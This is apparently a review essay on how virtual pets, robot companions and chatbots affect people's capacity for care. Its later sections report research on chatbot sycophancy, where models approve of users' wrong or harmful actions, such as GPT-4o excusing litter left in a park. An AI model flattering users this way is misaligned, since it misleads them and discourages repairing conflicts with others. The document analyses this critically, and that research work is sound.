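According to their weekly logs, the children played for nearly an hour a day on average. In interviews, 47 of them called the dog a pet rather than a video game, often because it looked and behaved like a real pet or needed looking after. Several said they adjusted to what they thought it wanted. One boy avoided the bubble blower because it scared his dog. Another child did not want to keep the dog forever, in case it grew too fond of her and would "wait and wait and wait" after she switched it off. She was wrong about the software,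 but she had imagined how her loss of interest might affect someone else, as a good friend needs to do.

The gain in scores is harder to interpret because Tsai had no separate control group. Comparing the same children before and after the game cannot show whether the gain came from looking after a puppy or from the pleasure of borrowing a console. A group that borrowed a racing game would have helped distinguish the two. The consent form also included the purpose of the research, which was to find out whether children can learn to understand others' feelings and "treat animals nicely by playing a computer game". A nine-year-old who had enjoyed three weeks with a virtual puppy could easily guess which answers would please the researcher.

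If tending the dog caused the gains, the children who tended it most should have gained most. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship, Tsai found a correlation of 0.35 between the number of caring acts children logged and their gain in humane attitudes. Differences in logged care would therefore account for about 12% of the differences in gain. Caring acts had almost no correlation with humane attitudes before the game (0.03), so the children who logged the most care had not started out kinder to animals. But a child eager to please might both log more care and give kinder answers afterwards.

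The gain in empathy, by contrast, had a statistically significant correlation with entering the dog in contests (0.31) but not with caring acts (0.18). Tsai suggests that contests require a lot of play and training beforehand, and that some children entered them for the dog's sake. Yet the training that children logged correlated with neither gain. Tsai calculated 32 correlations between activities and scores, of which one or two would typically look significant by chance, so the link between contests and empathy may mean little.

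In the thesis, empathy rose by 2.0 points among the 33 children who had never owned a dog and by 1.6 among the 18 who had. The second rise narrowly missed statistical significance, partly because the group was small. Humane attitudes improved more among the children who had owned a dog, by 9.2 points against 5.2. Dodd and colleagues cite the thesis as evidence that virtual pets improved empathy only in children without previous experience of real ones, but the figures do not support so sharp a contrast.

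The study lasted only three weeks, relied on self-report, and did not test whether the gains lasted after the consoles were returned. It gives modest support to the idea that tending a creature with simulated needs makes children express more sympathy, and it suggests that the creature need not be able to die. The study did not test whether a more demanding pet would have had a larger effect, because every child had the same undemanding dog.

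### A pet that can look unhappy

In *Caring for mobile phone-based virtual pets can influence youth eating behaviors*, Byrne, Gay and colleagues (2012) ran a randomised field experiment with 39 American adolescents. Those given a virtual pet sent it photographs of their breakfasts by mobile phone. Some pets reacted only positively, while others could react positively or negatively. Adolescents whose pet could react either way were twice as likely to eat breakfast as those with an always-positive pet or those in the control condition.

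This is the most direct evidence here that an artificial companion can be too agreeable to have much effect. If a pet is pleased whatever happens, its owner learns nothing from its pleasure. When it can also look unhappy, its good moods are informative and the owner has a reason to act. Byrne and colleagues restored one kind of friction that companions remove, a consequence of the user's behaviour.

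But the pet's reactions made adolescents take better care of themselves. The trial did not measure whether they became more attentive to anyone else, or whether they ate for the pet's sake rather than to avoid an unpleasant picture. It had 39 participants across three conditions, so a few skipped breakfasts could have changed the result considerably.

Negative feedback isn't always necessary, either. In *Using virtual pets to promote physical activity in children*, children spent three days with a virtual pet that grew fitter and learned more sophisticated tricks as they met their exercise goals. They were active for about an hour more each day than children who used an equivalent system without a pet. But the pet's progress depended on what the children did, so it was more responsive than a pet that is happy regardless. Dodd and colleagues also describe a virtual fish that became more elaborate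 as its owner walked more. Participation in that project declined over time, and a three-day trial would be too short to show a similar decline.

### How children treated a robot dog

*Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, by Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment with AIBO. The researchers observed 80 children aged roughly three to six in individual sessions of about 45 minutes. Each child played with both AIBO and a stuffed dog of similar size, and the researchers varied which came first. During play, an interviewer asked questions such as whether the dog could feel happy or whether it was all right to hit it. The researchers then coded the children's behaviour from video.

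| Behaviour | Times with AIBO | Times with stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Affection, such as petting and hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Attempts at reciprocity | 683 | 180 |
| Exploration | 221 | 150 |
| Apprehension, such as flinching | 143 | 1 |
| Mistreatment, such as hitting and throwing | 39 | 184 |
| Making the dog move or speak in play | 20 | 207 |

The children gave similar answers about the two dogs. Averaged over the relevant questions, 63% granted moral standing to AIBO and 67% to the stuffed dog, for example by saying it was wrong to hit the dog or leave it alone for a week. But they were far rougher with the stuffed dog, despite what most of them said about how to treat it. Young children's answers about moral standing are therefore a poor guide to how they will behave.

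The children's gentleness towards AIBO looks encouraging but has several possible explanations. They may have thought that AIBO could be hurt. They may also have been afraid of it, since a child who flinches when a robot stands up is unlikely to throw it. Children also know from experience that a plush toy is soft and safe to throw, so they may have had less reason to be gentle with one.

"Reciprocity" also meant less in this study than it does between friends. The researchers counted any behaviour in which a child responded to the dog and expected it to respond in kind. In one example, a child saw AIBO looking for a ball, put the ball in front of it and said "Kick it!" This is a form of cooperation, since the child noticed what the robot seemed to want and helped. But what the robot seemed to want never conflicted with what the child wanted, whereas a real dog might have needed to go outside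 in the middle of the game.

### What adult owners thought they owed a robot

Adult owners formed bonds with AIBO but did not generally believe that they owed it anything. *Hardware companions?* (2003) analysed 6,438 posts in online AIBO forums and found talk of the robot's mental states in 60% of cases and of social rapport with it in 59%. *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009) gives the number of owners as 182. Moral standing came up much less often. *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) puts the share at 12% of posts, including any that said AIBO had rights, deserved respect, could receive care or could be to blame for something.

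The 12% is probably an underestimate of what owners felt, because nobody had asked them about it. People who discuss only batteries on a robot forum may still feel that they have duties to their robots. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes an owner in Massachusetts, Genie Boutchia, who felt guilty for playing less with her old AIBO than with her two newer ones. Although she knew that the robot had no feelings, she felt guiltier still when a buyer offered $850 for it, and she decided to keep it.

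In a study of 72 children aged 7 to 15, 76% granted AIBO moral standing when asked directly, compared with 86% for a live dog. But Kahn, Kanda and colleagues point out that these figures are hard to interpret. Two of the five questions asked whether it would be all right to throw AIBO away or destroy it, and a child might say no simply because the robot was expensive.

They therefore tested a clearer case with 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that an operator secretly controlled. A researcher then interrupted their game to put Robovie in a closet, and the robot protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. In later interviews, the children generally thought that Robovie deserved fair treatment and that people should not harm it psychologically. But they also thought that people could buy and sell it, and that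 it was not entitled to be paid for its work. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to think it had feelings or moral claims. So a machine's protest can make children feel that they owe it something, though much less than they would owe a person.

### Companionship without responsibility

Kahn, Friedman and colleagues suspect that relationships with robot pets will be morally "impoverished". One reason they give is that caring about something that isn't alive is a derivative kind of care, as when a driver cries because a tow truck is taking away an old car. People may have to learn about life and personality from living beings before they can project them onto a machine. The other reason is that robots reproduce only part of what an animal does, so children might develop less well if robots replaced animals and people.

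Responsibility is a large part of what is missing from a relationship with a robot dog. Kahn said in a University of Washington account of the research, "You don't have to feed AIBO, and he doesn't really care about you". He and Friedman feared that children would come to accept companionship without the responsibilities that normally come with it. Kahn told the Christian Science Monitor that a real animal's needs teach children that "their own desires don't always come first".

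This is an early form of the argument about frictionless companions, and the AIBO experiments do not settle it. A 45-minute session can show how a child treats a robot, but not how growing up with one affects the child. The comparison with a real dog also assumes that the child would otherwise have one and look after it. Many families cannot keep a dog because of allergies or a landlord's rules, and in others a parent does all the walking. The animal rights group PETA welcomed robot pets because their buyers had recognised that they "aren't up to the commitment" of a real animal. A child in such a home loses little practice in care, because AIBO replaces a soft toy or a television programme.

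*Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (2022) offers a more ambitious defence. It concedes that a robot cannot be a true friend in Aristotle's sense, which requires two people who each wish the other well for the other's sake. But it argues that children treat friendship partly as exploratory play, and that a robot could help them practise affection, moral imagination and reasoning, as imaginary companions and objects they give a personality already do.

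The comparison with imaginary friends has some force, because an imaginary friend has only the needs the child invents and objects only when the child wants it to. If a companion without real needs were enough to spoil a child's character, imaginary friends should spoil it too, and few parents seem to fear that.

The article also reports the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection that kindness aims at somebody's welfare and a robot has none, so a wise person would see that being kind to it achieves nothing and would not count it as virtue. Sparrow may be right about virtue, but people can practise a skill without benefiting anyone. A student who learns resuscitation on a mannequin does the mannequin no good but may later save a life. This works because the mannequin resembles a body in the ways that matter. The value of practising care on a robot therefore depends on how closely its needs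 and reactions resemble those of people or animals, and hearts that fill at the press of a button do not resemble them much.

Turkle gives a reason to doubt that robots work like imaginary friends. A teddy bear is passive, so a child who decides that it wants a hug has to imagine the want. A robot doll cries or calls out "Hug me!", and the child only has to respond. The AIBO experiment fits this account: children made the stuffed dog move or speak 207 times, but AIBO only 20 times. The robot seems to have displaced much of the pretending that the defence relies on. It also gave the children something to respond to that they did not control, which an imaginary friend cannot do. Children may well benefit from both kinds of play, but we can't use evidence about one to draw conclusions about the other.

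The defence also requires that designers not present the robot as equivalent to a human companion, for instance by having it return affection as a true friend would. It also requires parents, developers and marketers to answer for improper use. Sony advertised a later AIBO as having six emotions, which would probably not have met the first condition.

The article mentions Moxie, a conversational robot that the company Embodied designed for children, and notes that social robots can adjust their behaviour to a child's needs and interests. A Tamagotchi's owner had to follow the toy's timetable, whereas a robot like this adapts to the child. In that respect it is closer to a chatbot companion than to a virtual pet, even if it has a face and a body, so results from Nintendogs may not apply to it. In 2022 the article reported a lack of long-term studies of how robots affect children's social and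 emotional development. It attributed this partly to manufacturers not having built the robots for relationships lasting more than a few weeks or months. Many children in existing studies were also meeting a complex robot for the first time, so their enthusiasm may have reflected novelty.

### Pets for people who cannot keep an animal

Some owners choose a robot pet because it demands little. Illness, frailty or housing rules prevent many old people from keeping a dog, and Kahn and Friedman were hopeful about robot pets for this group, though they worried about children. A woman who has raised a family and nursed her husband already knows that other people have needs, so she does not have to learn it from a robot.

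Paro, a robot baby seal that responds to touch, is one such pet. In the *London Review of Books* in 2006, Turkle described an old woman whose son had chosen not to see her any more. The woman stroked Paro and told it, "Yes, you're sad, aren't you." Turkle thought the woman was trying to comfort herself by comforting the robot, which "understood nothing". That raises the objection that robot pets deceive their owners. But the scene also shows that a person who can no longer feed or walk an animal may still want to look after something. Paro let the woman act as a carer without the work of keeping a pet.

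Responses vary a good deal. Turkle also observed 40 old people with a Furby, an AIBO and My Real Baby, a robotic doll. According to the US National Science Foundation, some explored the machines as objects, while others felt both drawn to them and repelled by the bond. Dodd and colleagues describe a project that gave old people a virtual pet on a tablet at home. The participants generally enjoyed it, but one concern was that they might turn to the pet when lonely instead of seeking help from other people.

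Jonathan, a 74-year-old man in Turkle's nursing-home research, kept a My Real Baby robot doll in his room. He wished it were cleverer, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person. "The robot wouldn't criticize me," he said. A robot seal for someone who can no longer walk a dog removes work that the owner cannot do, whereas Jonathan wanted to avoid other people's judgement, which he could still face. A modern chatbot could give him the conversation he wanted from the doll.

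## Whether habits formed with machines carry over to people

Jonathan's wish for a robot that would not criticize him matters to other people only if having one would change how he treats them. Psychologists call it carry-over when the way someone deals with machines changes the way they deal with people. Displacement can do harm without carry-over, but carry-over is necessary for machines to change what users expect of people, or for rehearsing with a chatbot to have any benefit.

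Similar behavior toward machines and people doesn't by itself show that habits carry over from one to the other. A bad-tempered man may shout at his smart speaker and at his children simply because he is bad-tempered. To isolate carry-over, researchers have to change how people deal with a machine and then see how those people treat somebody else.

### Habits, norms and views of minds

Suppose Ruth snaps at her chatbot whenever an answer disappoints her. She may form a habit and, when she is tired, snap at people too without thinking. She may also learn a norm. After a year of opening conversations with her own troubles and no greeting, she may think that is an ordinary way to begin a call. Or she may change her view of what minds deserve. If she can insult and reset something that talks about its feelings, and no harm follows, she may come to care less about feelings in general.

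Each route should affect Ruth's behaviour differently. A habit should show most when she is tired or rushed, and in situations like the ones where she practised it. A norm comes with a sense of where it applies, so she could follow one with machines and another with friends. A changed view of minds should affect how she treats people she has never spoken to. She might also acquire that view without any practice, just by watching a machine or reading about one.

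### Why seeing a mind in the machine might matter

The Princeton psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano give a general account of carry-over in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*. Their account depends on whether users see an AI as conscious, knowingly or not, and takes no position on whether any AI is. They argue that a humanlike face, voice or way of talking leads people to attribute a mind to a machine, including agency (deciding and acting) and experience (feeling pleasure or pain). This activates a schema, a mental model that also guides how they deal with other people, so how they treat the machine affects how they treat humans. On this account, swearing at a toaster should do little harm, because people don't apply the schema to toasters.

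There is good evidence that people attribute minds to machines, often without meaning to. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment in which 469 people each met one of four characters called Ray, three of them AIs and one human. People explained the humanlike AIs' behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions, but their use of such explanations did not correlate with whether they said Ray had a mind. So a user who insists that a companion is only a program may still respond to it as they would to a person.

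There is less evidence that seeing a machine as conscious makes habits more likely to carry over to people. In a study by Velez and colleagues, 184 people played a video game with a partner they believed to be either a human or a computer, then decided how to divide money with a stranger. Those who thought a human had helped them were more generous to the stranger. Those who thought a computer had helped them expected less in return from others and gave less. This fits the account, since people passed on kindness only when they presumed their partner had a mind. But the experiment varied whether people believed their partner was human, not whether they saw a machine as conscious, and users of AI companions know that no human is there. If the result holds for chatbots, years of kindness from a companion might not make a user more generous, and might even make them less so.

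Guingrich and Graziano also cite a study that followed 18 families with a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks. The researchers reported that the aggressive tone of children's loud commands often carried over into conversations with friends and family. One parent said their son would start shouting when he was not listened to, because he assumed that parents respond to shouting as Google does. That sounds more like a norm than a habit, since the boy had a belief about what gets a reply. However, children also shout at their parents in homes without smart speakers, and the study had no comparison group. Guingrich and Graziano have since run a trial of companion use lasting weeks, which belongs with the other trials of that length.

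### Rudeness to voice assistants

In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 people to compare their politeness towards voice assistants with their politeness in general. James Gaskin, a professor of information systems at Brigham Young University, became interested in the subject when his five-year-old daughter spent hours giving orders to Amazon's Alexa. He asked her to say "please", but the word confused the device (*Yelling at Siri or Alexa doesn’t make you a jerk*, The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019).

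BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019) reports that researchers expected to find a link between how people treat voice assistants and how they treat other people, but found none. Some of the people angriest with Siri had among the highest scores for being nice to children and pets. The study had 274 participants, enough to usually detect a correlation of about 0.17 or more, so it could have missed a weaker one.

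The lack of any link is still a little surprising, because temperament alone should make people who are rude to machines somewhat ruder to everyone. Participants may have put assistants in a category of their own, or the measures may have been too rough to pick up the difference. The second explanation is plausible because the study relied on people who shouted at their devices to report their own kindness to neighbours.

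Burton's explanation was that being mean to an assistant has no consequences, since it stays cheerful and helpful. This explains why people are rude to machines, but not why the rudeness doesn't carry over to people. The researchers also thought that the assistants of 2019 were not humanlike enough to affect adults, and that they would have found a stronger effect with children or a robot with expressive eyes. Their participants were college students, whose manners had largely formed. So the study is much more reassuring about adults who are rude to a smart speaker than about teenagers who talk to a chatbot for an hour every night.

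### The "bungo" experiment

In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) taught 22 children aged five to ten a nonsense word, "bungo". Each child talked to an animated character on a tablet, with a hidden researcher supplying its lines. The character explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. All the children learned to use the word. They then talked to a second character, a parent and a researcher they had not met, each of whom slowed down without mentioning "bungo". Parents tried slowing down again at home.

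| Partner who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 |
| Parent, at home (parents' reports) | 11 of 20 |

A habit alone would not produce this pattern. The children had practised saying "bungo" only minutes before, yet most sat patiently while the researcher dragged out a question. Some smirked or glanced at their parents, so they had noticed the slow speech. They said the word matter-of-factly to the characters, but 11 of the 13 who used it with a parent were playful about it. One girl laughed and said, "You're not a robot, mama!" before she tried it. Hiniker told the University of Washington (2021) that the children showed "really sophisticated social awareness". They saw the word as a chance to play with a parent, but followed the rule against interrupting when they were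 with a stranger.

The experiment is good evidence that children can quickly carry a way of speaking from a machine to a person, and that they choose where to use it. It is not evidence that rudeness spreads, though Guingrich and Graziano cite it for that claim. "Bungo" was a new word with no hostility in it, and a mother who suddenly talks like the robot is more or less inviting her child to join in a game. A child who learns from a smart speaker that nobody has to say "please" might be just as selective and drop the word only at home. That would still matter, because most caring takes place at home.

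### From blaming ChatGPT to writing to a subordinate

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) tested harmful carry-over more directly in *How Human is AI?*. They recruited 200 Americans who supervised others at work, and had them use ChatGPT to draft a toy company's public statement about a harmful product and then to discuss an ethical dilemma. Participants were randomly assigned to praise ChatGPT's answers, blame it and tell it to feel ashamed, express anger, or stay neutral. Afterwards they replied to an email from a fictional subordinate, Jamie, who admitted to forgetting a critical testing step. To catch anyone who let AI write the reply, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and dropped the 19 replies that contained it.

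People who had blamed ChatGPT wrote harsher emails than those who had praised it. Their emails averaged 2.08 for hostility, against 1.21 in the praise group, and 2.78 for disappointment, against 1.61. These differences are large, with a Cohen's d of roughly 0.8 if the groups were about equal in size. The scores describe what people wrote, which makes them better evidence than people's own judgments of how polite they are.

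Participants were randomly assigned to blame or praise the chatbot, so temperament cannot easily explain the gap between the groups. But the reported comparison is between blame and praise, so praise may have made people kinder as much as blame made them harsher. The design also favored carryover, because participants scolded a chatbot for poor work and minutes later wrote to somebody who had done poor work. Scolding an imaginary employee on paper might have had the same effect, in which case the effect had little to do with machines. A mood that lasts ten minutes is not yet a habit, though someone who scolds a chatbot all day at work might seldom be out of that mood.

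The study also suggests why such behaviour might persist. Raters who did not know the conditions judged that ChatGPT improved its answers more when users praised it (3.70 on a five-point scale) or were angry with it (3.53) than when they stayed neutral (2.84). If anger gets better work out of a chatbot, users have an incentive to keep getting angry. Anger might also make a human subordinate work harder, but it would probably lead them to look for another job as well.

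### Whether emotional AI makes people treat workers worse

Someone who never speaks harshly to a machine could still come to think less of people. Kim and McGill (2024) tested this in five main experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*. They reason that one example can change how people judge a whole category, as when thinking about a scandalous politician lowers trust in politicians generally. An AI that seems to have feelings seems almost human, but people still credit it with less of a mind than a person, so it lowers their view of what humans are like.

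| What participants saw | Outcome | More emotional AI | Less emotional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| The same videos, with comparable abilities to a human's | Dehumanization of people in general (1 to 7) | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| The same videos, with X-ray and infrared vision | Dehumanization of people in general (1 to 7) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
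| An AI therapist, or a program that analyses surveys | Dehumanization of people in general (1 to 7) | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| An article on AI's grasp of emotion, or on its lack of it | Chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one | 65% | 52% |
| A customer-service AI that adapts to emotions, or one that writes summaries | Gave a 25-cent bonus to a fund for service staff | 37% | 50% |

The harsh treatment in the first experiment included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Before choosing a gift card, participants read about dehumanizing conditions in Amazon's warehouses. The reversal with X-ray vision supports Kim and McGill's explanation, because a robot so unlike a human no longer serves as an example of one. So does a result from the AI therapist experiment, in which an AI that made brilliant diagnoses but did not respond to emotions had about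 the same effect on people's view of humans as the survey program.

The effects are mostly small, and participants only watched or read about AI rather than talking to it. The two outcomes that involved real money also have other possible explanations. An enthusiastic article about AI might make a technology company more attractive. Readers who learn that an assistant can handle customers' emotions might conclude that the staff need less support. Kim and McGill did find that participants rated people as 5 or 6 points out of 100 less fully human after reading about emotional AI. But they proposed that seeing AI as more human leads participants to see people as less human and then treat them worse, and in their statistical models this chain accounts for only a small part of the difference, roughly 0.04 out of 0.51 for the gift cards and 0.03 out of 0.54 for the donations.

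Guingrich and Graziano expect people who treat a humanlike AI well to treat others better, whereas Kim and McGill expect anyone who sees feelings in an AI to value humans a little less, even if they are kind to it. Both could be true of the same person. Ruth might speak more gently to Helen and care less about the woman who packs her parcels. The remedies conflict, however. LSE (2025) recommends that companies stress how AI differs from people and remind customers when they are dealing with a human. On Guingrich and Graziano's account, this should weaken the carry-over of all habits, including good ones.

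### Companions that accept abuse and subordination

Some AI companions tolerate treatment that no friend would accept. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists tolerance of abuse and subordination among the traits that might damage users' relationships, but presents the causal links as hypotheses for others to test. Its general list of causes suggests why companies would build such companions. Companies have commercial reasons to keep users engaged, and they may design for what users want in the moment rather than what they would want on reflection.

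Guingrich and Graziano describe how abuse of chatbots could carry over to people. An angry user insults a chatbot, which replies pleasantly or neutrally. The user feels relief and faces no consequences, so they do it again. Over time they become more ready to lash out at anything that talks, including people. The email experiment gives this habit route some support over a few minutes, but it doesn't show that the effect builds up over months.

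A man can subordinate a companion without being rude to it. He may speak courteously to one that drops any stated preference as soon as he objects, and he might learn the norm that a good partner gives way. Studies that score insults or "please" and "thank you" would miss this. A better test would be how he responds when his wife wants to spend the holiday with her sister. This effect is also still a hypothesis, and the children who stopped saying "bungo" in front of a stranger show that people can keep separate rules for machines.

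The opposite hypothesis is that people who take out their aggression on a machine are less likely to take it out on other people. The designer Michal Luria has proposed "cathartic objects", such as a cushion that shakes harder the more sharp tools a person sticks into it. Guingrich and Graziano doubt that these would help, because research on venting has found that it does not reliably reduce aggression and can increase it. But they go too far in concluding that even telling a chatbot about one's anger could only make a person more aggressive. In one of the studies they cite, writing about anger failed to relieve it, which is not the same as making it worse. Complaining to a chatbot about Owen, as Ruth does, is also different from abusing the chatbot.

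*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* defines harm by comparing a world with the companion to one without it, and to one where designers had built it more responsibly. To test whether a companion's tolerance is harmful in this sense, researchers would have to compare its users with people who have no companion, and with users of a firmer one, such as an assistant that ends abusive conversations.

### Practising difficult conversations with AI

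Good behaviour may carry over too, as the rise in empathy among Tsai's Nintendogs players suggested. Medical schools have a practical interest in this because actors who play patients are expensive. In *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot*, Müller, Lemberg and colleagues (2026) had 162 students in Berlin each hold one typed conversation with a chatbot playing a patient. Depending on their stage of study, students discussed treatment options for diabetes, encouraged a woman with lung disease to change how she lived, took a sexual history, or told a heavy smoker that he had lung cancer. After the conversation, which typically took 22 minutes, the chatbot graded the student on eight criteria, including empathy, and suggested improvements.

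Students rated their preparedness for such a consultation at an average of 5.89 out of 10 before the conversation and 6.83 afterwards. The reported effect size was d = 0.58, the average gain divided by the spread of the gains. But the students rated themselves, and nobody watched them with a patient. There was no control group, so reading a leaflet might have raised their confidence as much. Another 39 students talked to the chatbot but never gave a second rating. The feedback also did little to distinguish between students, since 92 of the 162 received a grade of exactly 85%. Confidence has some value if it stops a young doctor from putting off a painful conversation, but it can rise without any gain in skill.

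Studies with autistic people come closer to showing a change in behaviour. Hiniker and colleagues describe one in which autistic children who interacted with a social robot went on to speak and interact more with other people than children in an active comparison group did. In another, autistic people who used a conversational agent for social skills training interacted more skilfully than those who did not. Unlike the medical students' ratings, the first result concerns dealings with real people. But the amount of interaction measures sociability rather than care, and the training was for people with particular difficulties, so neither study shows what a chatbot would do for the average user.

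If such practice carries over, a nightly conversation with a companion may be practice too. A critic who cites the harsh emails to Jamie should also allow that praising a chatbot may have made other participants kinder. But training differs from casual company in ways that matter for carry-over. A medical student knows which conversation she is preparing for, plays the person giving care, and gets feedback. Ruth has no such goal when she complains about Owen, and the chatbot does the listening. Still, Ruth may talk to her companion every evening for years, far longer than the student's 22 minutes of practice, and enough repetition can form habits that nobody intended.

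The value of practice also depends on how difficult the partner is. Only the medical students who tried to persuade a patient to change her habits showed no statistically significant gain. Their scores rose by an average of 0.50 points, not far below the 0.85 points for those who delivered the cancer diagnosis, so the difference may be due to chance. But Müller and colleagues suggest that a fundamentally supportive chatbot may struggle to imitate real patients in this situation, who are torn and resistant, and some students complained that their patient was unrealistically friendly. If a chatbot is too agreeable even when instructed to play a patient, a companion designed to please will give its users still less practice with people who resist them.

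## Whether flattering advice makes people less willing to repair a conflict

A chatbot too agreeable to play a difficult patient may also be too agreeable to help with a real quarrel. Tolerance of conflict is a person's willingness to stay engaged in a disagreement, consider that they may be at fault, and help put things right afterwards. It is part of the capacity for care because friends still have needs when someone is angry with them.

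Suppose after Owen's third cancellation Ruth tells all their friends that he is selfish, and Owen hears about it. She asks a chatbot whether she went too far, and it replies that she was only being honest about her feelings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026) measured how often chatbots give replies like this and how such replies affect people's willingness to make amends.

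### Approval, agreement and warmth

Cheng and colleagues define social sycophancy as a model's general affirmation of users, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. Earlier research mostly tested whether models would agree with factual claims that can be looked up, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Users can't look up whether they treated someone unfairly. A chatbot can also flatter users by contradicting them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects the user's claim while affirming the user.

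A model can avoid one kind of sycophancy and still show the other. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never gave way on simple factual tests, but it accepted the user's framing in five of ten Reddit conflicts. This small sample illustrates the distinction but doesn't measure its size.

Warmth is also distinct from flattery, since a friend can understand Ruth's hurt and still tell her to apologise. Yet some tests count such understanding against a chatbot. *FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT, a widely used benchmark for social sycophancy, because one of its scores penalises any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent answer. Users may also find warmth and sycophancy hard to separate. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a link between sycophancy and empathy, and finds that people respond well to one facet of sycophancy,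 excitement, but not to another, obsequiousness.

The *Science* paper mostly avoids this problem by scoring whether a reply approves of what the user did, whatever its tone.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The paper's main measure is the action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = replies that approve ÷ (replies that approve + replies that disapprove)

Cheng and colleagues applied it to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Four were proprietary, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven had downloadable weights, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another language model classified the replies, and the researchers checked its classifications against those of human raters.

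| What the models read | Number of items | Human approval | Average model approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful actions | 6,560 | not reported | 47% |

The Reddit posts come from a forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The human rate for these posts is zero because the researchers selected only posts where the vote went against the writer.

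The paper's main result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the paper labels each model's result with its difference from the human rate of 39% or 0%. If so, models approved of the user in about 87% of the advice cases, not the 58% that a 49% relative increase would give.

The formula also leaves out replies that neither approve nor disapprove. A typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions, so an approval rate of 47% among those replies means that it endorsed roughly one in ten of all the harmful actions. That is still a lot for statements about lying to an employer or forging a supervisor's signature.

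In one of the Reddit cases, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted reader replied that the lack of bins was deliberate and that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that the person was not in the wrong. It called their intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

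The only claim in this reply that may be false is that parks usually have bins. The reply is still sycophantic because it approves of the act and shifts the blame to the park. It also leaves out whoever had to take the bag down. That omission matters most for care, and it was typical of the flattering replies in the experiments, which were significantly less likely than critical ones to mention or consider the other person's perspective.

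### Whether Reddit is a fair comparison

Strangers on a forum devoted to passing judgment may be harsher than the people someone would normally ask. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University addressed this point in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter published in *Science* in July. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's concern that highly rated comments may not capture real social life, in which "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." Meng also warned that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

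Cheng and colleagues replied, under the same title, that the right comparison depends on the role people expect the AI to play. Many users treat it as a neutral outsider, so the researchers compared it with people who had no stake in the conflict. They got similar results when they replaced Reddit readers with paid crowdworkers. They left open whether friends would differ from AI more or less than these outsiders do.

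Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants had a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, then decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Using Cheng and colleagues' method, the study found that 87% of AI advisers affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47% of human advisers, so the difference does not depend on how people behave on Reddit.

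The human advisers hardly argued, though. Outright challenges occurred in 3% of conversations with a human and in none with the AI. The humans differed from the chatbot mainly by withholding approval, and they wrote far less, about 65 words per conversation compared with the chatbot's 525. These were strangers discussing a donation, and Helen might be franker about a mutual friend. Still, human company may contain less disagreement than the first premise of the argument about companions suggests.

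### Chatbots in 2026

Newer models still have this problem. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four models in April and May 2026 on 1,000 pairs of accounts of Reddit conflicts. Each pair described the same conflict from both sides, and the model had to say whether the narrator was at fault. A model that clears both narrators is favouring whoever is speaking. The study tested each model through both the public app and the programming interface that developers and most researchers use.

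| Model | Cleared both sides, consumer app | Cleared both sides, programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

For three of the four models, the app was roughly twice as likely as the programming interface to side with both parties. Most published tests use the programming interface, so they may understate how often ordinary users encounter this behavior. Klem and Peters suggest that companies' instructions to make the apps warm and supportive could explain the gap, but their study could not establish the cause.

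This measure is more dependable than the paper's other scores because it needs no judge. GPT-4o judged that 53% of a sample of replies accepted the user's framing of the conflict, while two human raters put the figure at 31% and 36%. But the paired test allowed only two verdicts, so a model that found neither person at fault would also count as siding with both.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested more models, but on economic decisions rather than quarrels. They sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. The researchers found no upward or downward trend since 2024.

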